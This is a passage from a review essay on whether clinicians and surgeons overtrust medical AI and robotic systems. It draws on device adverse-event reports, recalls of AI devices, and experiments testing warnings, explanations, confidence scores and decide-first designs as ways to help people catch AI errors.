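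The rates also don't show how often robots harm people. Alemzadeh and colleagues read 86 reports of deaths, in which the reporters attributed half to the inherent risks of surgery, 12% to the patient's history and 7% to mistakes by surgeons or staff. The rest gave no cause. Malfunctions were more common in reports of injuries, appearing in 254 of 410. In *Robotic Urologic Surgery*, Nik-Ahd, Souders and colleagues looked at reports from 2007 to 2017 and found no urological death that the reporter attributed to a malfunction.

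Who files a complaint also affects which causes it mentions. Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the reports that Alemzadeh and colleagues collected, and a device database is less likely to include a surgeon's mistake than a broken instrument. By contrast, Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues (2026), in *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, describe 61 American malpractice cases in which most claims concerned human error rather than malfunctions. But patients who sue for malpractice have to accuse someone of negligence, so neither collection can show what share of harm surgeons cause.

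### Robotic surgery since 2015

Hsieh and Huang (2025), in *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery*, counted 66,651 MAUDE reports on da Vinci robots from January 2015 to June 2025, a period with an estimated 15.9 million operations. A separate study used Intuitive Surgical's own database, which covers every operation worldwide with the da Vinci X and Xi models in 2022, whether or not anyone filed a report. Pham (2025), in *AUA 2025*, gives the results as Marco Paciotti presented them to American urologists. The table converts all three sets of figures to rates per 100,000 operations:

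| Per 100,000 operations | MAUDE, 2000–2013 | MAUDE, 2015 to mid-2025 | Manufacturer's database, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 609 | 420 | – |
| Operations with a troubleshooting alert | – | – | 2,450 |
| Injuries | 80 | 55 | – |
| Deaths | 8 | 3 | – |
| Conversions to another technique | 45 | 22 | 50 |
| Operations called off | 15 | 2 | 70 |

(The figure of 15 includes operations that the team postponed.)

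Injuries and deaths per operation seem to have fallen considerably between the two MAUDE periods. Robots may have improved and surgeons gained experience, but part of the fall may come from how operations were counted. Alemzadeh and colleagues counted only American operations. The later count of 15.9 million looks like a worldwide total. It averages 1.5 million a year, and the manufacturer recorded 1.84 million operations worldwide in 2022 for just two models. If most of the reports come from American hospitals, dividing by worldwide operations makes the later rates too low.

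The manufacturer's database shows how much MAUDE misses. Surgeons called off operations about 33 times as often as the later MAUDE reports suggest, and switched to open surgery or to keyhole surgery without the robot more than twice as often. Differences in the years and models covered, and possibly in definitions, are unlikely to explain a 33-fold gap.

MAUDE may also make robots look more dangerous than they are. *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* (Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, 2025) pooled 25 studies with 3.3 million operations and found malfunctions in 1% of operations, more often in the instruments than in the console or the robot itself. But only about 10 patients per 100,000 were injured because of a malfunction, compared with 55 injuries per 100,000 in MAUDE. The most likely explanation is that most malfunctions are never reported to MAUDE, while many of the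 injuries that are reported had some other cause.

Comparisons between robot models are even less reliable. Hsieh and Huang found that reported injuries were 29.9 times as frequent with the da Vinci SP, which operates through a single small cut, as with the X and Xi, while reported deaths were only 6.2 times as frequent. The SP may carry more risk, or surgeons may use it for different operations, but the large difference between the two ratios could also mean that people report minor injuries more readily when they involve the SP.

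### The TruDi navigation system

A navigation system can mislead a surgeon who is in full control of the instruments. The best-known recent case is TruDi, the sinus surgery system to which Acclarent added a machine-learning algorithm in 2021. According to a February 2026 Reuters investigation, republished by Tuoi Tre News, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the three years or so before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events afterwards.

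At least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to these reports. In most cases, TruDi allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments inside the patient's head. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain. Both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One suit also alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology.

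Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the company in 2024, told Reuters that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between TruDi or its AI and any injury. It argued that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. Reuters could not verify the allegations in the lawsuits.

Reports increased from fewer than three a year to about 25, but this alone does not show that the AI made TruDi less safe. If surgeons used the system nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation would not have changed. Nobody has published the number of operations. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident, and publicity about the AI could have made people more likely to file them.

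It is also unclear whether the algorithm affects the function that allegedly failed. Acclarent said the algorithm identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Most of the alleged errors concerned the instrument's position. An ordinary tracking fault, such as the patient's head shifting relative to the scan, could produce the same error without any AI. To find out whether the algorithm was involved, investigators would need to know which functions were switched on and compare the instrument's recorded position with its true one.

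Similar doubts apply to other AI devices. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports on devices in the FDA's list of AI products, of which at least 115 mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports and classed 108 as possibly related to AI. Another 148 contained too little information to tell.

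More of these tools are arriving. *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform* (Eydis, 2026) describes TESSA, a system for keyhole surgery on joints. TESSA builds a three-dimensional model from the patient's MRI or CT scan and lays it over the live video. This should make a large mismatch between the model and the joint easier for the surgeon to notice than if the model were on a separate screen.

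### Recalls of AI devices

A recall is better evidence of a faulty device than a single adverse event report, because the manufacturer has to correct the product or remove it from use. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recalls among 60 of the 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, a kind of error that human supervisors are meant to catch.

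About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's authorisation, roughly double the share for all devices authorised through the same route, known as 510(k). This route requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but does not require trials on patients. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. If users do trust new devices too much at first, many faulty devices are in use when their users are least suspicious, but the recall notices do not include information on how suspicious users were.

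Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 43 recalled devices among 903 and linked them to the problem codes in MAUDE and in European safety notices. Twelve of the recalled devices had reports of usage problems, such as a failure to use the device as its manufacturer expected, and 11 had reports of software problems. The recall rate was 39% among devices with a reported usage problem and 4% among the rest.

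Ren and colleagues conclude that usage problems most often triggered the recalls. Their data do not establish this, because they matched the codes to devices and not to particular recalls. A device might have had a usage problem one year and a recall for faulty software the next. The code for usage problems is also so broad that it could cover both entering a wrong setting and believing a wrong result. Manufacturers also have an interest in describing a problem as a user's mistake. After at least 16 reports that Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses, the company attributed some of them to "user confusion". It told Reuters that its device had missed only one event.

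### What the reports reveal about surgeons' trust

Overtrust means relying on a machine more than its record and the other available evidence justify. An adverse event report would be good evidence of overtrust if the machine's output was wrong, the surgeon acted on it, and something the surgeon could see or easily check at the time contradicted it. To show that the surgeon thought the machine was infallible, the report would also need evidence of what the surgeon believed.

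The TruDi strokes come closest. One patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". If so, he may have trusted a false display, or he may equally have checked it against the camera view and found nothing wrong. The public accounts do not mention what else he could see.

The same surgeon performed the operation that preceded the other stroke. That patient's lawsuit alleges that the surgeon had warned Acclarent of unresolved problems when the company was planning to add the AI. Reuters could not establish whether he did. If he did, he used the system knowing that it could go wrong, which would not fit a belief that it was infallible.

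A wrong result that nobody questions is not necessarily a sign of overtrust either. Babic and colleagues describe a patient whose heart scan analysis came back negative but who later developed serious chest pain. A CT scan then led to the discovery that the result was a false negative. The company blamed one of its analysts rather than its software. Until the pain began, the doctors may have had no good reason to doubt the result.

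Surgeons sometimes persist with a robot that they know has failed. In one report that Alemzadeh and colleagues discuss, an electronic component broke and the robot displayed an unrecoverable error. The surgeon moved the camera by hand instead of converting to another technique. The operation became very long, the gas that holds the abdomen or chest open leaked away, and the patient was injured. The surgeon cannot have thought the robot was working, so inadequate training or reluctance to start again with another technique would explain the decision better than trust in the robot.

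In other reports, people noticed a problem and recovered. Teams discovered 1,019 of the malfunctions in the 2000–2013 reports before the operation began. *Intraoperative robotic surgical system-related problems in robot-assisted thoracoscopic surgery* describes 15 problems during chest operations, none of which led to a complication during surgery. In one case the robot stopped because it detected an abnormal current, and in another because its power cable had come unplugged.

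MAUDE studies usually list conversions alongside injuries, but a surgeon who stops using a faulty robot and finishes the operation by hand has supervised it well. If a hospital treated every conversion as a failure, it could discourage surgeons from stopping when they should.

However, these faults are often obvious even to someone who trusts the machine, such as when a robot stops or a screen goes black. System errors and video problems made up 7% of the reports from 2000 to 2013 but led to 59% of the conversions. In the manufacturer's 2022 data, at most about one in 20 operations with an alert ended in a conversion or cancellation, so surgeons usually managed to carry on. A navigation display that is five millimetres out gives no warning, so surgeons' success with obvious faults is little evidence that they would notice this error.

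The reports don't show whether surgeons trust their machines too much. Some describe surgeons who knew about a fault, but MAUDE would contain such reports even if overtrust were common, because someone has to suspect a device before they can report it. Surgeons who never suspect their display may attribute an injury to bad luck or unusual anatomy and not file a report.

### What a report would need to record

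MAUDE already has codes for usage problems and for problems with the interface between human and device. To separate overtrust from an error that nobody could have noticed, reports would need several more specific fields:

| Information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| What the device showed and what was true | Establishes that the device was wrong, and by how much |
| Which AI functions were on, and the software version | Separates an AI error from an ordinary fault |
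| What else the surgeon could see at the time | Shows whether anything contradicted the device |
| When the surgeon last checked the device against a known landmark | Separates a missed check from a check that failed to reveal the error |
| Who or what noticed the problem first, and when | Separates errors that people catch from faults that trigger an alarm |
| What the surgeon did next | Shows whether the surgeon stopped, corrected the error or carried on |
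| How accurate the surgeon expected the device to be | Shows whether the surgeon thought an error was possible |

As an invented example, suppose the TruDi display was eight millimetres out in the skull puncture case. If the surgeon had checked it against a landmark two minutes earlier and blood was hiding the camera view, relying on the display would look reasonable. If the last check had been an hour earlier and the camera clearly showed the instrument somewhere else, it would look like overtrust. At present, both cases could produce the same short report of an injury with a navigation system in use.

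The surgeon's expectation is the hardest item to record accurately. After an injury, a surgeon who expects a lawsuit may have a reason to emphasise how much they trusted the device, or how carefully they checked it. Memory is also unreliable, as it was for the pilots who "remembered" cues that had never been there. Hospitals would get better answers if they asked surgeons in advance how often they expect a navigation system to be wrong by more than a few millimetres.

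The machine could record much of the rest. A navigation system could log its software version, the position it displayed and each time the surgeon checked that position against a landmark, and the hospital could store the log with the video of the operation. Logs from every operation would also show how many times the system was used and include the errors that surgeons caught, both of which MAUDE lacks. Intuitive Surgical's database of what its robots did in 1.84 million operations shows that a manufacturer can collect data on this scale, but it doesn't record what the surgeons believed.

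## Whether correcting trust helps people catch errors

Developers and hospitals already try to correct people's trust in AI by adding warnings, explanations and confidence scores, or by making people record their own answer before they see the AI's. Experiments on these remedies also test the belief view, which predicts that correcting people's beliefs will help them catch a larger share of the AI's errors.

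A remedy can change how much someone trusts a program overall, or it can help them see which outputs to doubt. Suppose a radiologist reviews 100 scans from a program that is right 90% of the time, and has a *d′* (the measure of how well someone tells right outputs from wrong ones) of 1.5. All the numbers here are invented:

| | Catch rate | False override rate | Wrong results per 100 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
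| Before any remedy (*d′* = 1.5) | 44% | 5% | 10.1 |
| Trusts every output less (*d′* = 1.5) | 59% | 10% | 13.1 |
| Knows better which outputs to doubt (*d′* = 2.5) | 80% | 5% | 6.5 |

When people trust every output less, they catch more of the AI's errors but also override some of its correct outputs. Because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones nine to one, patients end up with more wrong results overall. When people know which outputs to doubt, they catch more errors without this increase in wrong results.

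Many studies measure only how much people say they trust a system. A radiologist who lowers their trust rating by ten points for every scan may look better calibrated on average but be no better at telling which scans the system misread.

### Warnings and stated limits

The simplest way to try to correct people's trust in an AI is to put a warning on the screen. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After students chose one diagnosis, they saw an argument for the other, supposedly from ChatGPT. Half the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

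Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The estimate is so uncertain that the warning could have roughly halved or doubled the share who switched. The researchers made the cases ambiguous on purpose, so switching was not necessarily a mistake, and these figures don't measure how often students caught errors. These students resisted the AI's advice even without the warning, so it had little room to make a difference.

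A more specific warning did better in Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026). In their first experiment, 175 university students used pictures of tissue samples to decide whether a patient had an invented disease, which depended on whether the sample had more dark or light cells. An AI's suggestion appeared above each of the first 60 samples. It was wrong for ten of them, all with 40% dark and 60% light cells. Beforehand, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read nothing about its accuracy.

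| What students read | Share of the AI's errors they caught | Their later estimate of its error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of recommendations are wrong | 87% | 27.3% |
| 80% of recommendations are correct | 80% | 35.0% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 71% | 22.3% |

(The true error rate was 16.7%.)

The only clear difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group that read nothing, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI's errors. By then the students who had read nothing were following the AI more than they had at the start, while the warned students had stayed about as careful. All three groups overrode only 1 or 2% of the AI's correct suggestions, so the warning had no visible downside.

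This looks like good news for the belief view until one compares the last two columns. The students who read nothing gave the most accurate estimate of the AI's error rate, and still followed its errors most often. They overestimated how often it was wrong, too, so a belief that it was nearly perfect can't explain why they followed it. The warning may have worked by making students look harder at each sample. (They gave their estimates at the end, so some may have believed something different at the start.)

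Looking harder helped because the answer was visible in the picture. In Kıyak's ambiguous cases, a student who took the warning seriously would have found nothing that settled the question. A warning may therefore help only when the supervisor can recognise the error once they look for it. Warnings would then be more useful for catching an invented sentence in a discharge summary than for catching an error about a subtle tumour.

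Even in the tissue task, a warning did not fully undo the AI's influence. In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, a general message about possible errors and biases also helped. But in the third, students who had both the AI and the warning still made more errors than students who classified the samples without AI.

A course on AI might do more than a sentence, but Qazi's trial cannot settle that, because all its physicians had taken one.

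Developers can also describe how a system fails. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 British adults an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Beforehand, some participants saw no examples of its output, while others saw confident examples, unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction for the same lesion.

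People who learned about this weakness rated trust and accuracy for individual lesions differently from people who saw no examples. The groups' scores on a general questionnaire about trust in the system did not clearly differ after the researchers adjusted for people's earlier attitudes. Confident and unconfident examples had similar effects.

The particular lesions a participant saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how far case-by-case trust departed from the AI's real performance, and the introductory information accounted for about another 3%. Participants' trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 lesions. Participants also never had to decide whether to accept a prediction, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone would have caught more errors.

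### Explanations

Unlike a warning, an explanation could in principle expose the bad reasoning behind a particular output. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. But *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations made wrong advice harder to resist.

In one study, 257 medical students in Wuhan, China, each answered 15 questions about which of five medicines to prescribe. For each question, they divided 100 percentage points among the medicines, saw GPT-4o's recommendation and then divided the points again. Half of the students also saw the AI's reasoning. A payment rule rewarded honest probabilities. The AI was right about 73% of the time, and the students had scored about 62% on similar questions.

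With an explanation, students gave the right medicine 93.7 points on average when the AI was correct, compared with 87.4 without one. When the AI was wrong, the explanation cut the points on the right medicine from 14.3 to 9.4. The size of the effect depended on what the student had thought first:

| Student's first choice | AI's recommendation | Points on right medicine, no explanation | Points on right medicine, with explanation |
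|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2 | 96.8 |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6 | 88.4 |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7 | 21.3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9 | 3.6 |

A supervisor is most useful when they know the right answer and the AI is wrong, as in the third row. The explanation did the most harm in that case. It helped by about the same amount when the student was wrong and the AI was right.

Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate a student would have to believe the AI was to justify their change of mind. Suppose a student gives a medicine 30 points and the AI then recommends it. If the AI is right 73% of the time and its errors fall evenly on the other four medicines, the student should move to about 82 points. A student who moves to 90 is treating the AI as right about 84% of the time.

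By this measure, students without explanations treated the AI as 84% accurate when it was correct and 76% accurate when it was wrong. With explanations, the figures were 88% and 79%. Students trusted it somewhat too much in every condition, but 79% is far from infallible. They also gave less weight to wrong advice than to right advice, so they could partly tell the two apart.

On balance, the explanations helped by about 3 points per question, because the AI was right more often than not. If the same effects held for other systems, explanations would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 44% of the time. A hospital that wants better average answers may want explanations even though they lead people to catch fewer of the AI's errors. Khanna and colleagues would prefer to show them selectively, for example only when the AI is very confident. That approach depends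 on how well the AI's confidence predicts whether it is right.

A smaller trial found the harm without the benefit. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 junior medical students to answer questions with no explanation, correct explanations or misleading ones. There were 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Solan (2026), in *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy*, gives the results:

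| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence (1 to 3) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Share of wrong answers that were the option the misleading explanation favoured | 25% | 30% | 70% |

In the first and third rows combined, students chose the favoured wrong option about 64% of the time after a misleading explanation and 20% of the time without one. On the questions with the most persuasive explanations, 82% of students chose that option, compared with 42% on those with less persuasive explanations.

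The students had not yet started their main hospital rotations, and without help they did about as well as someone guessing among five options. They had little knowledge to test an explanation against. Oddly, correct explanations barely helped them, but the trial is too weak to show that correct explanations are useless in general, and Khanna's older students gained from them. In both trials, a plausible explanation of a wrong answer made students more likely to accept it. Xu and colleagues found the same with lay people judging moles.

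Visual explanations have had less effect in either direction. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 American clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Systematically biased AI predictions cut their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing them which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to restore it. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of diagnosing genetic syndromes from faces, participants' confidence fell slightly more after wrong predictions if they could see which areas the AI had used. This is the desired response, but the difference was too uncertain to rely on.

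### Confidence scores

With a confidence score, a supervisor can see directly which outputs to doubt. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (AAAI 2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested how much the score's accuracy matters. Their 184 participants were members of the public, and the tasks were 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each, so the results apply to medicine only by analogy.

Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own answer. The AI was right on ten of the 20 puzzles. On eight puzzles, the label was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. On seven this was reversed, and on the other five the label was medium.

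Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the AI's answer when the confidence label matched the truth, but by only 2 when the label was misleading. They were more likely to follow wrong advice if it came with high confidence, which lowers the catch rate, and rejected right advice much more often if it came with low confidence, which raises the false override rate.

The 20-point gain is probably more than a hospital could expect. Fregosi and colleagues called a score calibrated if it was high for a right answer and low for a wrong one, so a calibrated score in their experiment always pointed towards the right decision. No real program can guarantee that. Calibration normally requires only that, for example, outputs given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, which leaves 20% that are wrong despite a fairly high score.

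In an invented example of a realistic confidence score, a program reads 100 scans. It marks 80 as high confidence and gets four of them wrong, and it marks 20 as low confidence and gets six wrong. A radiologist who carefully rereads only the 20 low-confidence scans can find up to six of the ten errors. But the radiologist may be less likely to find the other four than if the scans had no label, because those four are marked high confidence.

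Khanna's experiment also tested a kind of confidence score. Half of the students saw only the AI's first choice, and the other half saw its top two with probabilities, such as 70% for one medicine and 30% for another. Among students who got no explanation, those who saw probabilities gave the right medicine 18.2 points when the AI was wrong, compared with 10.4 for those who saw one choice. When the AI was correct, those who saw probabilities gave the right medicine slightly fewer points (85.7 compared with 89.0), and overall accuracy was about the same.

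Some of that protection may have come from the second choice, which was presumably sometimes the right medicine. Adding an explanation removed most of the protection, lowering the points from 18.2 to 11.6. Khanna and colleagues suggest that students treated the probabilities as a reason for caution until they read a persuasive case for the first choice.

### Assistants that respond to a person's trust

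If users trust an AI too much at some moments and too little at others, showing the same warning every time will often be wrong. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) therefore built assistants that change what they show according to the user's current trust. Doctors recruited online diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms, and lay people answered school science questions. Each person answered first, saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, made a final choice, and then learned the right answer. After each of 30 cases, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

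When the AI disagreed with their first answer, doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. In these cases, they also rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. This link between trust and missed errors is stronger than earlier studies of clinicians had found, perhaps because the researchers measured trust just before each decision instead of once at the end.

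The AI was wrong in almost three cases out of ten, and the doctors learned of each error as soon as they had answered. A doctor who rated it nine out of ten had usually seen it fail several times, so the link is still not with a belief that the machine is perfect.

When trust was above 8, the adaptive assistant added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. For example, it suggested bronchitis and then mentioned what else could cause the symptoms. At those moments, acceptance of wrong advice fell by 10 to 23% and final accuracy improved by 8 to 20% across the three versions of the experiment, one of which used doctors. When trust was below 5, the assistant gave reasons in favour of its answer, and people rejected less of its good advice. Giving both kinds of reasons in the same session worked better than giving either alone.

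Showing such reasons every time helped less. When the AI was overconfident, people with high trust did worse if they always saw reasons for doubt than if they never did, perhaps because they stopped reading them.

The researchers also tested a forced pause, which gave people no new information. When trust was high, lay people had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before giving their own. This too reduced their acceptance of wrong advice. A message that the AI was "thinking", shown when trust was low, did not make them accept more good advice. Pausing may also explain part of the benefit of explanations, since people who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before answering.

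Each group had only 20 doctors. Hospitals also rarely learn the right answer seconds after a decision. The assistant requires a measure of how much the user trusts it, which Srinivasan and Thomason could not accurately infer from people's behaviour, so a hospital might have to ask its doctors to rate their trust after every patient.

### Making people think first

Researchers have also tried to get people to examine each output without giving them new information. In 2023, Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu gave 20 physicians connected with Dokkyo Medical University in Japan 20 cases based on real patients (*Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, 2024). Each case came with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, which included the right one in half of the cases. The physicians had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses.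 Ten of the physicians also had to say whether they thought the right diagnosis was on the list.

The physicians who answered this extra question included the right diagnosis in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who answered it correctly judged 87 of the 100 lists that contained the right diagnosis, but only 36 of the 100 that did not. They said that about three-quarters of the lists contained it, when only half did. At the end, they put the AI's accuracy at 72.5%, compared with 45% in the other group. That difference could also be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the exercise made anyone more sceptical.

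The study was small, and by its own estimate a proper test would need about 158 people. The likely problem is that a physician who does not know the diagnosis cannot tell whether it is missing from a list, however sincerely they consider the question.

Cognitive forcing usually means a stricter design, in which people must commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. The best-known case for it, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's *To Trust or to Think* (2021), reported that such designs reduced overreliance on AI. The reasoning is that people who see the AI's answer first may look only for evidence that supports it, whereas judging the case first gives them an answer to compare it with.

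Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with an AI that gradually broke down. Their 48 participants, whom the paper calls physicians, included 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with a suggestion from the AI for each recording. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate in validation. In the study, it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the screen also showed a picture of the sound from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

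Half of the participants saw the AI's suggestion before listening. The others listened, gave an answer and a confidence rating, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.

With the AI's help, participants classified 81% of the first ten recordings correctly and 58% of the last ten. The AI was wrong about all of the last ten, so participants caught 58% of its errors. Those who saw the AI's suggestion first caught 65%, and those who decided before seeing it caught 52%. The researchers had predicted the opposite. With 24 people in each group, the gap could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that deciding first gave a large advantage.

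Participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer knew enough to do better. Their first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, which also makes tiredness an unlikely explanation. From the second block onwards, their first answers were more accurate than their final ones, because they often gave up a right answer when the AI disagreed.

Only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked whether the system had changed. Average trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, and participants' confidence in their own answers fell from 3.39 to 3.04. Those who answered before seeing the AI's answer became less confident even in these initial answers, although the answers had not become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that participants doubted themselves instead of the AI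 because of the 96% figure.

A calculation makes that plausible. Suppose a doctor thinks they judge recordings correctly by ear 75% of the time (an invented figure) and believes the AI is right 96% of the time. If the doctor's errors are unrelated to the AI's, the doctor should expect the AI to be right in 89% of the cases where they disagree. A doctor who believes the instructions should nearly always defer to the AI. The Yakima physicist was in a similar position with the manufacturer's safety figure for the Therac-25.

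The same doctor should become suspicious after enough disagreements. If both accuracy figures were true, the doctor and the AI would disagree on about 27% of recordings, and only about one in 180 sets of ten recordings would have seven or more disagreements. But the doctor would have to keep count, and the experiment did not do this for them. Deciding first creates the record needed for this count, though these participants judged one recording at a time and never saw that record.

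The breakdown was faster and more complete than most real ones, and a doctor with a patient in the room would have more information than a sound recording. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the wrong suggestions in the last block from that of the mismatched pictures. Deciding first may still be worth the extra time for other reasons, such as maintaining doctors' skills and reducing their legal risk.

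### Which remedies raise the catch rate

Showing doctors reasons to doubt a particular answer when their trust is high has the best evidence for helping them catch a larger share of the AI's errors. A short pause and an explicit error rate have also helped, but only with lay people and students on fairly simple tasks. Confidence scores should help to the extent that they distinguish right outputs from wrong ones. Written explanations supporting the AI's answer lead people to catch a smaller share of errors, even where they improve average accuracy.

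Telling people about a system's weaknesses has changed their trust ratings, but there is no evidence yet that it helps them catch more errors. In the heart-sound experiment, participants trusted the AI less by the end, but they had also lost confidence in themselves. Doubting both equally would not help them decide whether to follow the AI's answer or their own.

These results give the belief view mixed support. An exaggerated idea of a machine's accuracy can plausibly make people give up right answers, and the heart-sound experiment is the clearest case of this in AI. But participants believed the AI was 96% accurate because the instructions said so, and the effect didn't require a prior conviction that machines are perfect.

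The attention and effort view explains why a ten-second pause can help, and why a warning worked when the error was easy to see. But it does not easily explain the heart sound results. Participants still missed four in ten of the errors in the last block, even though they wore good headphones in a quiet room, had no other patients waiting, faced no lawsuit and could replay each recording as often as they liked.

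People who worry more about distrust can point to the first block of that experiment, in which participants got 81% right with the AI's help and the AI alone got 90%. If a hospital responded to the last block by telling everyone to trust the AI less, it would probably widen that gap whenever the AI was working. Participants needed to know whether the AI was working, and they could not tell from a general warning or from their own first answer.

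## Whether human review can keep up with many AI decisions

A large hospital group can produce thousands of AI-drafted notes and AI-read scans a week, and each takes a reviewer time to check. Laws and professional rules make people responsible for these outputs, but mostly don't require anyone to show that reviewers catch errors.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, two competent people must normally confirm each match separately. The article has no such rule for diagnoses, and it doesn't set a catch rate or require anyone to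 measure one.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, examines why the awareness requirement is difficult to enforce. It also argues that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI, and so does too little about how design and working conditions cause automation bias. A provider can warn about automation bias in the manual, but it doesn't decide how many scans a radiologist has to read in a shift.

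None of this applies to medical AI yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The law firm Reed Smith places medical devices in the second group. Systems already on the market by then must follow the rules only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) describes a Commission proposal to make compliance easier for medical devices by moving them to a different part of the Act.

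In the United States, Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation in 2016. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so they needn't rely primarily on it. The FDA's guidance on this exemption, which it revised in January 2026, is therefore about what the software lets a clinician do. A developer can provide the software's reasons and sources without showing how often clinicians who read them notice a wrong recommendation. In Khanna's experiment, students who read the AI's reasons resisted its wrong advice less.

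Software that analyses scans doesn't qualify for the exemption. For programs that mark suspicious areas on an image, the FDA generally expects a study comparing how accurately clinicians read images with and without the program. This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring evidence that human review works. But the study usually takes place before the product goes on sale, with clinicians who know they are being studied.

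American physicians also answer to state medical boards. Ashoo quotes the 2024 policy of the boards' national federation, which holds the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm. Physicians who can't explain how an AI reached its recommendation still have to justify their own decision. The policy makes physicians responsible for errors they miss, but that doesn't mean they could have found them.

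### 10,000 drafts a week

Suppose the doctors in a hospital group sign 10,000 AI drafts a week, each draft takes a minute to review, and 2% of the drafts contain an error that matters. (These numbers are invented.) The doctors spend about 167 hours a week on review, roughly the working week of four people, and have 200 drafts with such errors to catch.

| Catch rate | Errors caught per week | Errors that pass per week | Review time per error caught |
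|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 32 | 168 | 5.2 hours |
| 30% | 60 | 140 | 2.8 hours |
| 70% | 140 | 60 | 1.2 hours |

All three catch rates are realistic. Junior clinicians found about 16% of the false statements in GPT-4o's medical information. Clinicians in the paediatric emergency department corrected 27% of the wrongly expanded abbreviations and removed 82% of the unsupported statements.

Even if doctors catch 70% of the errors, about 3,100 a year end up in signed records. Hiring more doctors to keep up with more drafts doesn't lower this number, because missed errors increase with the number of drafts. A better AI would lower it. If the AI made half as many errors and doctors still caught 30% of them, 70 would pass each week, the same number as if doctors caught 65% of the old AI's errors. By the break-even rule, doctors who catch 30% of these errors also do more harm than good if they spoil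 more than about one correct draft in 160.

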